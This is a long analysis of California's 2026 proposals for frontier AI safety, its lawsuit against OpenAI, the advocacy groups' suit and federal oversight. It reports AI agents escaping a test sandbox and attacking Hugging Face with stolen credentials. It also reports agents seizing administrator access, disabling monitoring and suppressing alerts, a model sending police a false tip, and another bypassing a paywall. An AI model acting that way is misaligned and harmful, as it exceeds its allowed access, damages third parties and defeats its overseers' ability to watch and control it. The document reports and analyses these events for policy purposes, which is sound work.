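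The Agency went furthest beyond Newsom's questions when it recommended a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Newsom warned in the press release that, without strict checks, companies' use of AI to create new models could make dangerous incidents more frequent and even leave people unable to see or control how the technology develops.

Bullock wrote that he had not expected to find a ban on recursive self-improvement on page six of the report. "Ban" may be too strong, because the governor's summary describes the proposal as a power to set a cap. Companies would face no limit until somebody used that power, and the limit might then be partial.

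Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. If a laboratory devoted 30% of its computing power to AI agents that write and test code for its next model, the state would learn that figure and could track it over time. If the state had the power to set a cap, it could order the laboratory to keep the figure below 20%.

Officials can check a number like this fairly easily, but they learn little from it about who is in charge. In one laboratory, the 30% might consist of routine tests that engineers designed. In another, AI agents might use only 10% and still choose the design of the next model. The second laboratory is much closer to RSI, but only the first would exceed a cap of 20%.

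A cap based on California's definition of RSI would have the opposite weakness. Because that definition covers only AI that works "without human input", a company could try to avoid the cap by having an engineer approve each step, even if the engineer understood little of what the AI proposed. Unless legislators find a way to combine the two approaches, they will have to choose between a measure that restricts some harmless work and a definition that companies can easily get around.

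AVERI wants verification organizations' first priority to be monitoring steps towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). Starting there would make sense, because nobody outside the companies can set a sensible cap without knowing how much of the development work AI already does. Writing the day before the report came out, Moses found no consensus on how a state should slow frontier model development.

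The cap would matter well beyond California because, according to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state. Some of them might move the restricted work elsewhere.

### Support and opposition

AI safety groups were enthusiastic. Jay Shooster, executive director of Citizen Safe AI, suggested that Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the recommendations became law. However, most of the published praise comes from the list the governor compiled, and his staff had reason to choose favourable comments.

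Some of the supporters also have a stake in the outcome. Andrew Freedman, who called the report a "full-throated endorsement" of independent verification organizations, is from Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813. AVERI exists to promote audits. Their support shows that the proposals make sense to people who know the subject, but they already wanted something like this before the Agency wrote its report.

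Freedman expected legitimate questions about how to turn the report into legislation, and disagreements over logistics, timing and cost. He argued that these were no reason to wait, given how quickly AI is advancing. This is a good argument for starting work on a bill, but not for passing one with a vague trigger for shutdowns. Officials who did not know when they could use this power might fail to use it in an emergency.

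Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. He had worked on the 2025 report that led to SB 53. Moses wrote that AI laboratories tend to oppose letting a government shut down models on its own initiative, but he expected some version of that power to pass.

Other observers distrust the companies' support for regulation. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The recommendations give this suspicion some support, since both companies had asked for auditors inside laboratories and Anthropic had asked for graduated shutdown measures. But press accounts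 of the companies' requests did not mention state-written standards or a cap on RSI.

The governor's list of supporters includes no industry association. Technology trade associations opposed the July draft of SB 813, which included a state-written minimum standard but would not have required developers to hire auditors. They are likely to object more strongly to a bill with compulsory testing and a shutdown power, so the warm reception in November is weak evidence of how much opposition such a bill would face.

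### From recommendations to law

None of the proposals is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, but Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign them.

AVERI urged Newsom to act now by calling a special session of the Legislature or using powers he already has. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported that Woodside also wanted Newsom and the Legislature to act now. A special session would save time because, under California's constitution, laws passed in one take effect on the 91st day after it ends.

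A bill passed in a regular session usually takes effect the following January, so if the Legislature passed one in the summer of 2027, companies would not have to comply until January 2028. Moses listed the faster options. Legislators can add an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or attach the measure to the state budget. A governor can also use an executive order or emergency powers, though it is doubtful that either could support a permanent system of standards and audits.

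A two-thirds vote requires 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. SB 813 easily passed the Senate by that margin, but only after the Legislature had removed the state-written standards. Two-thirds support would be harder to get for a compulsory version.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and said California has the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet its strongest. He intends to work quickly with the Legislature, starting when he takes office in January 2027, to enact safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He also said companies should not be able to grade their own safety.

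Becerra's list includes four of the Agency's five main proposals but omits the cap on RSI. He may have left it out to keep his statement short, and he said he would "calibrate further" where the evidence called for it. But the incoming governor has not yet promised to support the cap, which is the proposal legislators would find hardest to define.

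## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California can act against an AI company under existing law. On 16 November 2026, two days before the recommendations came out, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because its AI agents had attacked other organisations' computers. He relied on general statutes that predate frontier models by decades.

### The 2026 incidents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or using websites. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hundreds of them reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging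 Face's servers.

The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July.

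Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Those 700 allegedly took roughly 17,600 hostile actions, or about five a minute for two and a half days.

More incidents came to light in the autumn. On 23 September, news organisations reported that OpenAI's agents had gained access to an Australian government health database and tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which began the advocacy groups'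 lawsuit, lists all four incidents.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked the company itself, and that swarms of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to its critical systems. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, described these as escapes from containment, but "lost control" could also cover an agent that misbehaved without leaving the sandbox. The total therefore does not show how many outside systems the agents reached.

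In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later it published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both findings against the company.

### From investigation to complaint

Other states had also reacted to the Hugging Face attack. Pennsylvania had joined a group of 15 states demanding more information from OpenAI, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

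Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September. He already had some leverage over OpenAI because he had helped clear its corporate restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. This safeguard applied before any harm occurred, but it covered only one company, relied on that company's own committee, and did not prevent the July attack.

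On 30 September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena for information. His department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law, according to his *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Bonta accused OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). According to the complaint, the company gave the state some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

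He sued 47 days after serving the subpoena. The lawsuit may get him some of the missing information, since the state can now demand documents and question witnesses under oath as part of the case. If OpenAI refuses, a judge can order it to comply.

### What the state has to prove

Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The title of his complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53.

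The Unfair Competition Law is meant to stop companies from using unfair, unlawful or fraudulent practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Part of Bonta's case is about deception. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing and broke its own policies, including its Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring.

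To win its deception claim, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people. It does not have to show that the models fell below an official safety standard, which California does not have. The state could prove much of this claim by comparing OpenAI's published statements with the company's internal records, so the documents the state is still seeking are very important.

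Bonta also objects to the testing itself. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This claim is harder to judge because a court would have to decide how much care a laboratory owes the public when it tests a model nobody outside the company can use.

A public nuisance is something that endangers health or interferes with the use of property for a large number of people. Governments have used this old doctrine against polluters and, more recently, makers of lead paint. Bonta argues that unsafe AI testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself. OpenAI could reply that the July attack is over and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. To get a court to abate a nuisance, the state will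 probably have to show that the danger continues, which the later incidents help it do.

SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for much of the lawsuit. California itself considers the attack to have fallen below the Act's reporting threshold. The Act also has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which could protect OpenAI, while the Unfair Competition Law has no such exception.

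The allegation that OpenAI ignored its Preparedness Framework comes closer to a breach of SB 53. The state could still rely on the Act, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets plaintiffs enforce other statutes. The state would then have to show that the broken promise was part of the framework SB 53 requires, which covers only catastrophic risk.

The older laws apply more broadly to the Hugging Face attack than California's frontier AI law does. They apply regardless of a company's revenue or the computing power behind its model, and they do not require a death or injury.

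### Penalties and court orders

The state is asking for four things:

- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant;
- disgorgement, which means giving up the profits from the unlawful practices;
- abatement of the alleged nuisance;
- an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI change how it operates.

The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $5 billion.

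SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so it would be the stronger statute if the state could prove only a few serious breaches. The Unfair Competition Law could produce much larger total penalties if a company misled many people.

An injunction could matter more than either, because a court could, for example, order OpenAI to monitor every test continuously or to let an outside expert inspect its sandbox. Newsom's advisers want the Legislature to impose similar duties on all large developers.

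Other states are using their general laws in the same way. At least eight had already sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice. Florida filed its case on 1 June 2026 against five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation and accuses OpenAI of marketing its product as reliable and child-friendly while knowing it was unsafe. Florida's attorney general is a Republican, so support for this kind of enforcement crosses party lines. If Congress preempted state AI laws, whether such cases could proceed would depend on the wording of the savings clause.

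### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoena.

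The complaint about being singled out is partly justified. Anthropic's models caused two of the autumn incidents, and Johnson noted that METR had testified to Congress about weak monitoring across the industry. Many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

If every laboratory tests models in similar ways, a judge may hesitate to call OpenAI's methods unfair. But common practice is a weak defence against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own testing. No other laboratory has also disclosed an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face.

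Bonta also argues that OpenAI must have foreseen the attack because it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The warnings are reasonable evidence of what OpenAI knew, but using them against the company could lead other companies to publish less about the dangers they find. SB 53's transparency reports only partly limit that problem, because they need not include research like OpenAI's findings about monitoring.

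### The advocacy groups' lawsuit

On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in the same court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

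EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the groups want a court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. The second request closely resembles the cap on recursive self-improvement that Newsom's advisers proposed six days later, except that a judge would impose it without a new statute.

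The groups rely only on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they name recursive self-improvement as one of five unlawful practices. No California statute prohibits it, so they argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. Their argument is close to Bonta's nuisance claim, but they ask a judge to act on a much broader prediction of harm.

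Private groups, unlike the attorney general, must also have lost money or property themselves to sue under this law. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which supports this part of their case. Even if the groups win, they cannot collect civil penalties, which the law reserves for public prosecutors.

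Bonta's case is easier to win than the nonprofits' because he can point to a particular attack, a known victim and statements that he says were false. He is also asking for less, since OpenAI could keep developing its models while obeying an order to test them safely. The nonprofits would need a judge to halt the main work of five companies. By 13 November no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims and none of the companies had filed a response.

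### Enforcement after harm and control before it

Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and a trial could be years away. Even a much faster court could not have interrupted an attack that lasted two and a half days. To stop it in time, the state would have needed someone inside the laboratory who could detect the escape, and the authority to order a shutdown.

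The burden of proof also differs. In the lawsuit, California must prove that OpenAI broke the law, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. If the state required testing in advance, it could make a company show that its sandbox was secure before running a dangerous model in it. A company that withheld information would then delay its own work, whereas OpenAI could keep training models while it argued with Bonta over the subpoena.

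On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, and it ended the pause on 1 October, Headwaters Wire reported from the complaint. Bonta had served his subpoena the day before the pause ended. OpenAI chose when to start and end the pause, and no California official could have extended it until the company answered the state's questions.

Penalties are also of little use if the harm is large enough. In his complaint, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. Payment can compensate a business for a hacked server but could not repair that kind of harm.

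Liability helps prevent attacks because a company that expects to pay for one has a reason to secure its tests. That reason is weaker if the company expects an attack to go unnoticed, and some attacks went unnoticed for months.

General law is more flexible than SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, because a ban on unfair practices does not require anyone to predict how the next model will go wrong. But it also leaves laboratories uncertain about their obligations, since the Unfair Competition Law does not specify how secure a sandbox must be.

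An injunction could combine some strengths of both approaches. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction before trial if the state shows that it is likely to win, and can set rules for future tests. But the order would bind only OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and every other developer could continue testing as before, unless California sued them too or passed a law that covered them all.

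## Newsom's claim that Washington leaves AI companies to police themselves

California Governor Newsom's main argument for state AI safety rules is that Washington, which would normally set rules for every American developer, has not written any. In his press release of 18 November, he accused the federal government of a "reckless failure to create any form of meaningful AI oversight or accountability". He compared relying on the companies to police themselves to letting a fox guard a henhouse. He asked Congress and the president to adopt California's framework or use it "as a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

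Trump would agree with part of this. Seven weeks earlier, on 29 September, he had praised AI companies, telling reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Newsom's broader charge, that there is no meaningful oversight in any form, is harder to defend, because federal officials test AI models when the companies agree to it. His office described the federal approach more accurately elsewhere in the release, when it contrasted California's plan with "the voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington".

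### The repeal of Biden's reporting rules

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), the duties initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number California later used in SB 53. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

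A company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model weights and explain how it protected them. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and total computing power.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which the law firm Linklaters described as a signal that he wanted a lighter approach to regulation. The government lost information as a result, but it had never had control over AI models. Under Biden's order, a laboratory had to send the Commerce Department any test results showing that a large model could discover software vulnerabilities, but it did not need permission to keep training the model or to release it.

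Newsom can therefore blame Trump for ending the reporting duties, but not for abolishing a power to stop dangerous models. Under SB 53, California now gets a little of the lost information, because large developers must send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

### Federal testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the federal government. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models, and it has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

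The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained that CAISI concentrates on national security risks, such as whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. CAISI can test models before and after release. Companies may also give it versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions are useful because a finished chatbot will usually refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, which does not show whether it could.

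Tom's Hardware reported that by May CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased advanced models. California has no equivalent testing.

But a company can refuse to take part. Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier laboratory had joined, yet Meta was not among the five companies with agreements. CAISI also cannot order a company to act on its findings. If its testers found that an unreleased model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the company would have good reasons to fix the problem but could legally release the model anyway.

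Testing a model also reveals little about the laboratory that built it. Before the attack on Hugging Face, CAISI might have been able to show that OpenAI's agents were skilled hackers, but someone would have had to examine OpenAI's sandbox to learn that it was insecure. The auditors California wants to place inside laboratories could carry out that kind of examination.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This could get an urgent warning to the president sooner, but it could also pressure testers to go easy on a company he favours. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial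 intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### The June 2026 executive order

The best evidence against Newsom's claim is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the development of classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that specialises in electronic surveillance and codes, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

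Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with developers. Under the scheme, a company can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The company and the government can choose those partners together. They might, for example, let a power grid operator use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its software before attackers have an equally capable tool.

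The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but said it built "significant institutional architecture". This is fair, because the NSA would already have the methods and staff if Congress ever made such tests compulsory.

Trump also limited the order in ways that support Newsom's claim. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. He had rejected a draft in May that allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. The law firm A&O Shearman saw the 30 days as a compromise between national security officials and opponents of regulation within the administration.

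The scheme is also narrow. The NSA's tests measure only hacking ability, so the scheme would not cover a model that was bad at hacking but good at designing pathogens. The government also gets access shortly before a release, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

### The September accord

Trump made his remarks about self-policing on the day he signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an outside auditor assess them, and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

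The safety commitments between the White House and major AI developers have no enforcement mechanism. Trump called them "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members were to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

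When Newsom made his claim, the accord had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after the task force met the six companies, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
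- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, if the companies keep these promises, they will have outside auditors well before California is likely to require them.

California's auditors would be in a stronger position, because the state would license them and write the baseline standards. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors and set their own minimum standards, and no official can penalise a company that misses a deadline. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them.

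Voluntary arrangements also leave gaps in coverage. Microsoft lets CAISI test its models but did not sign the accord, while Meta signed it but was not among the five companies with testing agreements in May.

### The federal response to the 2026 incidents

The White House was monitoring the Hugging Face attack two days after OpenAI disclosed it in July, according to Revell (2026) in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

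In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and called its leaders' decisions "reckless", Kapko reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Neither step required OpenAI to change how it tests its agents.

Some states used stronger tools than the White House's monitoring. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated state consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. A company that ignores a subpoena risks a court order, a risk that monitoring alone does not create.

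Federal officials could also use general laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could bring a case much like Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes hacking a federal crime. In his June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise enforcing it against people who use AI to break into computers.

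Johnson reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that existing laws and regulations may offer no clear-cut answer when an AI agent breaks into a computer by itself. Intent is an obvious obstacle, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly covers people who access a computer knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI says its agents escaped.

The FTC may be better placed to act because it does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball thought it notable that he left out the FTC.

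The federal government's powers over exports and its own purchases are less useful here. It can restrict sales of advanced chips and other technology to foreign buyers, but an American company can train and test a dangerous model without exporting anything. A federal agency can demand safety tests before it buys an AI system, but the company can turn down the contract.

### Duties, inspections and the power to stop a model

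Newsom's claim is strongest if he means that federal law imposes no binding safety duty. Since the repeal of Biden's order, no federal rule written for frontier models has required their developers to test them, report on them or make them safe. General laws against fraud and hacking still apply and could make the accord slightly enforceable. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the FTC might treat the announcement as deceptive, though a company could avoid this risk by promising less.

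Newsom's claim is weakest if he means that no federal body can inspect a model. CAISI has inspected models dozens of times, and the NSA has expertise that few states could match. California's plans for inspection go further, but the state has not yet designated any verification organizations, so Washington is ahead in practice.

But CAISI's federal testers have no right to enter a laboratory or demand a model. Rob Reich, one of the four experts who advised California, said that the cafeteria at a frontier AI developer gets more oversight than its models do. His comparison understates how much testing takes place, but health inspectors do have more authority. They can visit a kitchen without an invitation and close it if necessary. CAISI's testers can do neither, so a company can withhold whatever it doesn't want them to see.

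Newsom is also largely right that Washington lacks the power to stop a dangerous model. No federal statute expressly gives an official this power. The president might try to use emergency powers, or the Justice Department might ask a court for an injunction, but those tools were not designed for AI and could fail or take too long. On 28 September OpenAI itself decided to halt the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. California cannot order a shutdown either unless the Legislature enacts the November recommendations.

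### The administration's case for light regulation

Trump argues that the United States leads the world in AI partly because it has refused to burden its companies with rules. He said in September that he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He also described AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. If strict rules slowed American companies enough for Chinese ones to overtake them, the world's most capable models would be outside American law.

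This is a serious objection to a cap on recursive self-improvement, which could slow American laboratories a great deal, but a much weaker one to compulsory audits. Trump has already asked six companies to hire auditors, set minimum standards and involve their boards. If companies can take these steps voluntarily without the country losing its lead, a law requiring the same steps probably would not threaten that lead either. It would mainly affect companies that would otherwise have skipped them.

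Some of the administration's allies doubt that Congress could write a good law. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, and that consensus was hard to reach. Rules about specific technical methods would quickly become outdated, but Congress could require companies to undergo audits and let an agency update what the auditors look for.

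Trump also said it was very hard for outsiders to examine these models because they are so complex. CAISI's record suggests that outsiders can examine them, at least for the risks CAISI studies.

The best argument for the accord is that it could serve as a trial, letting officials find out which controls and audits work before making any compulsory. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start rather than all the companies would ever do. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, pointed out that companies also need freedom to innovate to make their models safer.

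Defenders of SB 53 made a similar argument for it, but the law requires companies to report some of the evidence to the state. Under the accord, the auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's own board, so officials may not learn enough from the trial to judge it. Trump also continues to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball, which makes Congress less likely to act on the results.

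Other experts doubt that companies will restrain themselves while competing. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, argued that the public needs legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, because the harm from developers' unsafe decisions falls on other people. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, warned that incidents like the recent hacks will have greater consequences as models improve.

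### Newsom's political interest

Newsom also has personal reasons to attack Trump's record on AI. He is widely seen as a possible 2028 presidential candidate. He released the recommendations in Washington, D.C., two months before the end of his term, so other people will have to pass, pay for and enforce any resulting laws. In September he had revived parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A sceptic could conclude that he became concerned about weak regulation when it helped him politically.

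The 2026 incidents may also explain Newsom's change of mind, because opponents of the earlier bill could no longer call its concerns hypothetical. Republicans such as Hawley and Marshall, who have no interest in helping him, were investigating OpenAI too. Newsom had also signed SB 53 a year earlier, before any of the incidents.

Newsom's ambitions are a reason to be cautious about his language, but they do not affect whether CAISI can compel a company to cooperate, which anyone can check. With the phrase "any form of meaningful AI oversight", he dismisses a good deal of federal testing. His remark about the fox and the henhouse also applies in part to California, where companies still write their own safety frameworks.

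## The executive order against state AI laws and the agency actions that followed

Trump has asked AI companies for voluntary promises while trying to override state laws that impose binding duties on them. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which tells federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court, withhold money from some states that have them, and look for federal rules that could displace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends mainly on what the agencies do. After a year, they have produced only part of what Trump asked for.

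### The policy and the timetable

The order's stated policy is to keep the United States dominant in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). Trump complained that fifty sets of state rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, and that states increasingly make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. He also objected that some states regulate beyond their own borders.

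The executive order's objection that state laws burden start-ups is weak against SB 53, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues. The objection that state laws regulate beyond state borders is stronger, since a developer trains one frontier model for the whole country.

The order does not define what makes a state law "onerous", and nearly every regulation imposes some burden, so officials have wide discretion over which laws to oppose. Trump mentioned only one, a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which covers AI systems that disadvantage protected groups. California still had reason to worry because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

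Trump assigned these tasks:

| Official | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 |
| Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies onerous ones | 11 March 2026 |
| Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice that bars states with onerous laws from some broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
| Chairman of the FTC | Issue a policy statement on AI and deceptive business practices | 11 March 2026 |
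| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce identifies the onerous laws |
| All federal agencies | Decide whether to attach similar conditions to discretionary grants | None |
| Two White House advisers | Draft a recommendation for a federal AI law | None |

The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the federal government. If Commerce misses its deadline, a developer that wants SB 53 on the list cannot use the order to make the department act.

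### The task force and the list of onerous laws

S&P Global reported that the Justice Department established the task force in a memo of 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. The department has since gone to court over Colorado's law.

The task force's sole responsibility is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The think tank LawAI read the last phrase as permission to use any legal basis the department can find, though a judge would still have to agree.

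The Commerce Department's list was supposed to guide these lawsuits. At a minimum, the department had to identify state laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and state laws that may force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, so Commerce could name it as a disclosure law, even though it does not dictate a model's output. Being named would not show that SB 53 is unconstitutional. Courts often allow governments to require factual disclosures from businesses, and much of what SB 53 requires, such as a model's release date and intended uses, is plainly factual. A developer's assessment of catastrophic risk involves more opinion, so a challenge to that requirement would be stronger.

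It is unclear whether Commerce ever published the list. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives a publication date of 11 March and includes SB 53 among the laws identified as onerous. But the site is unofficial, and no official copy of the list appears to be public. The wiki entry is not enough to conclude that the federal government has formally condemned SB 53.

The uncertainty matters because other parts of the order depend on the list. A state loses access to the broadband money only if Commerce has identified one of its laws as onerous, and the FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes the identification. Trump allowed the task force to challenge laws that are not on the list, so it does not have to wait for Commerce.

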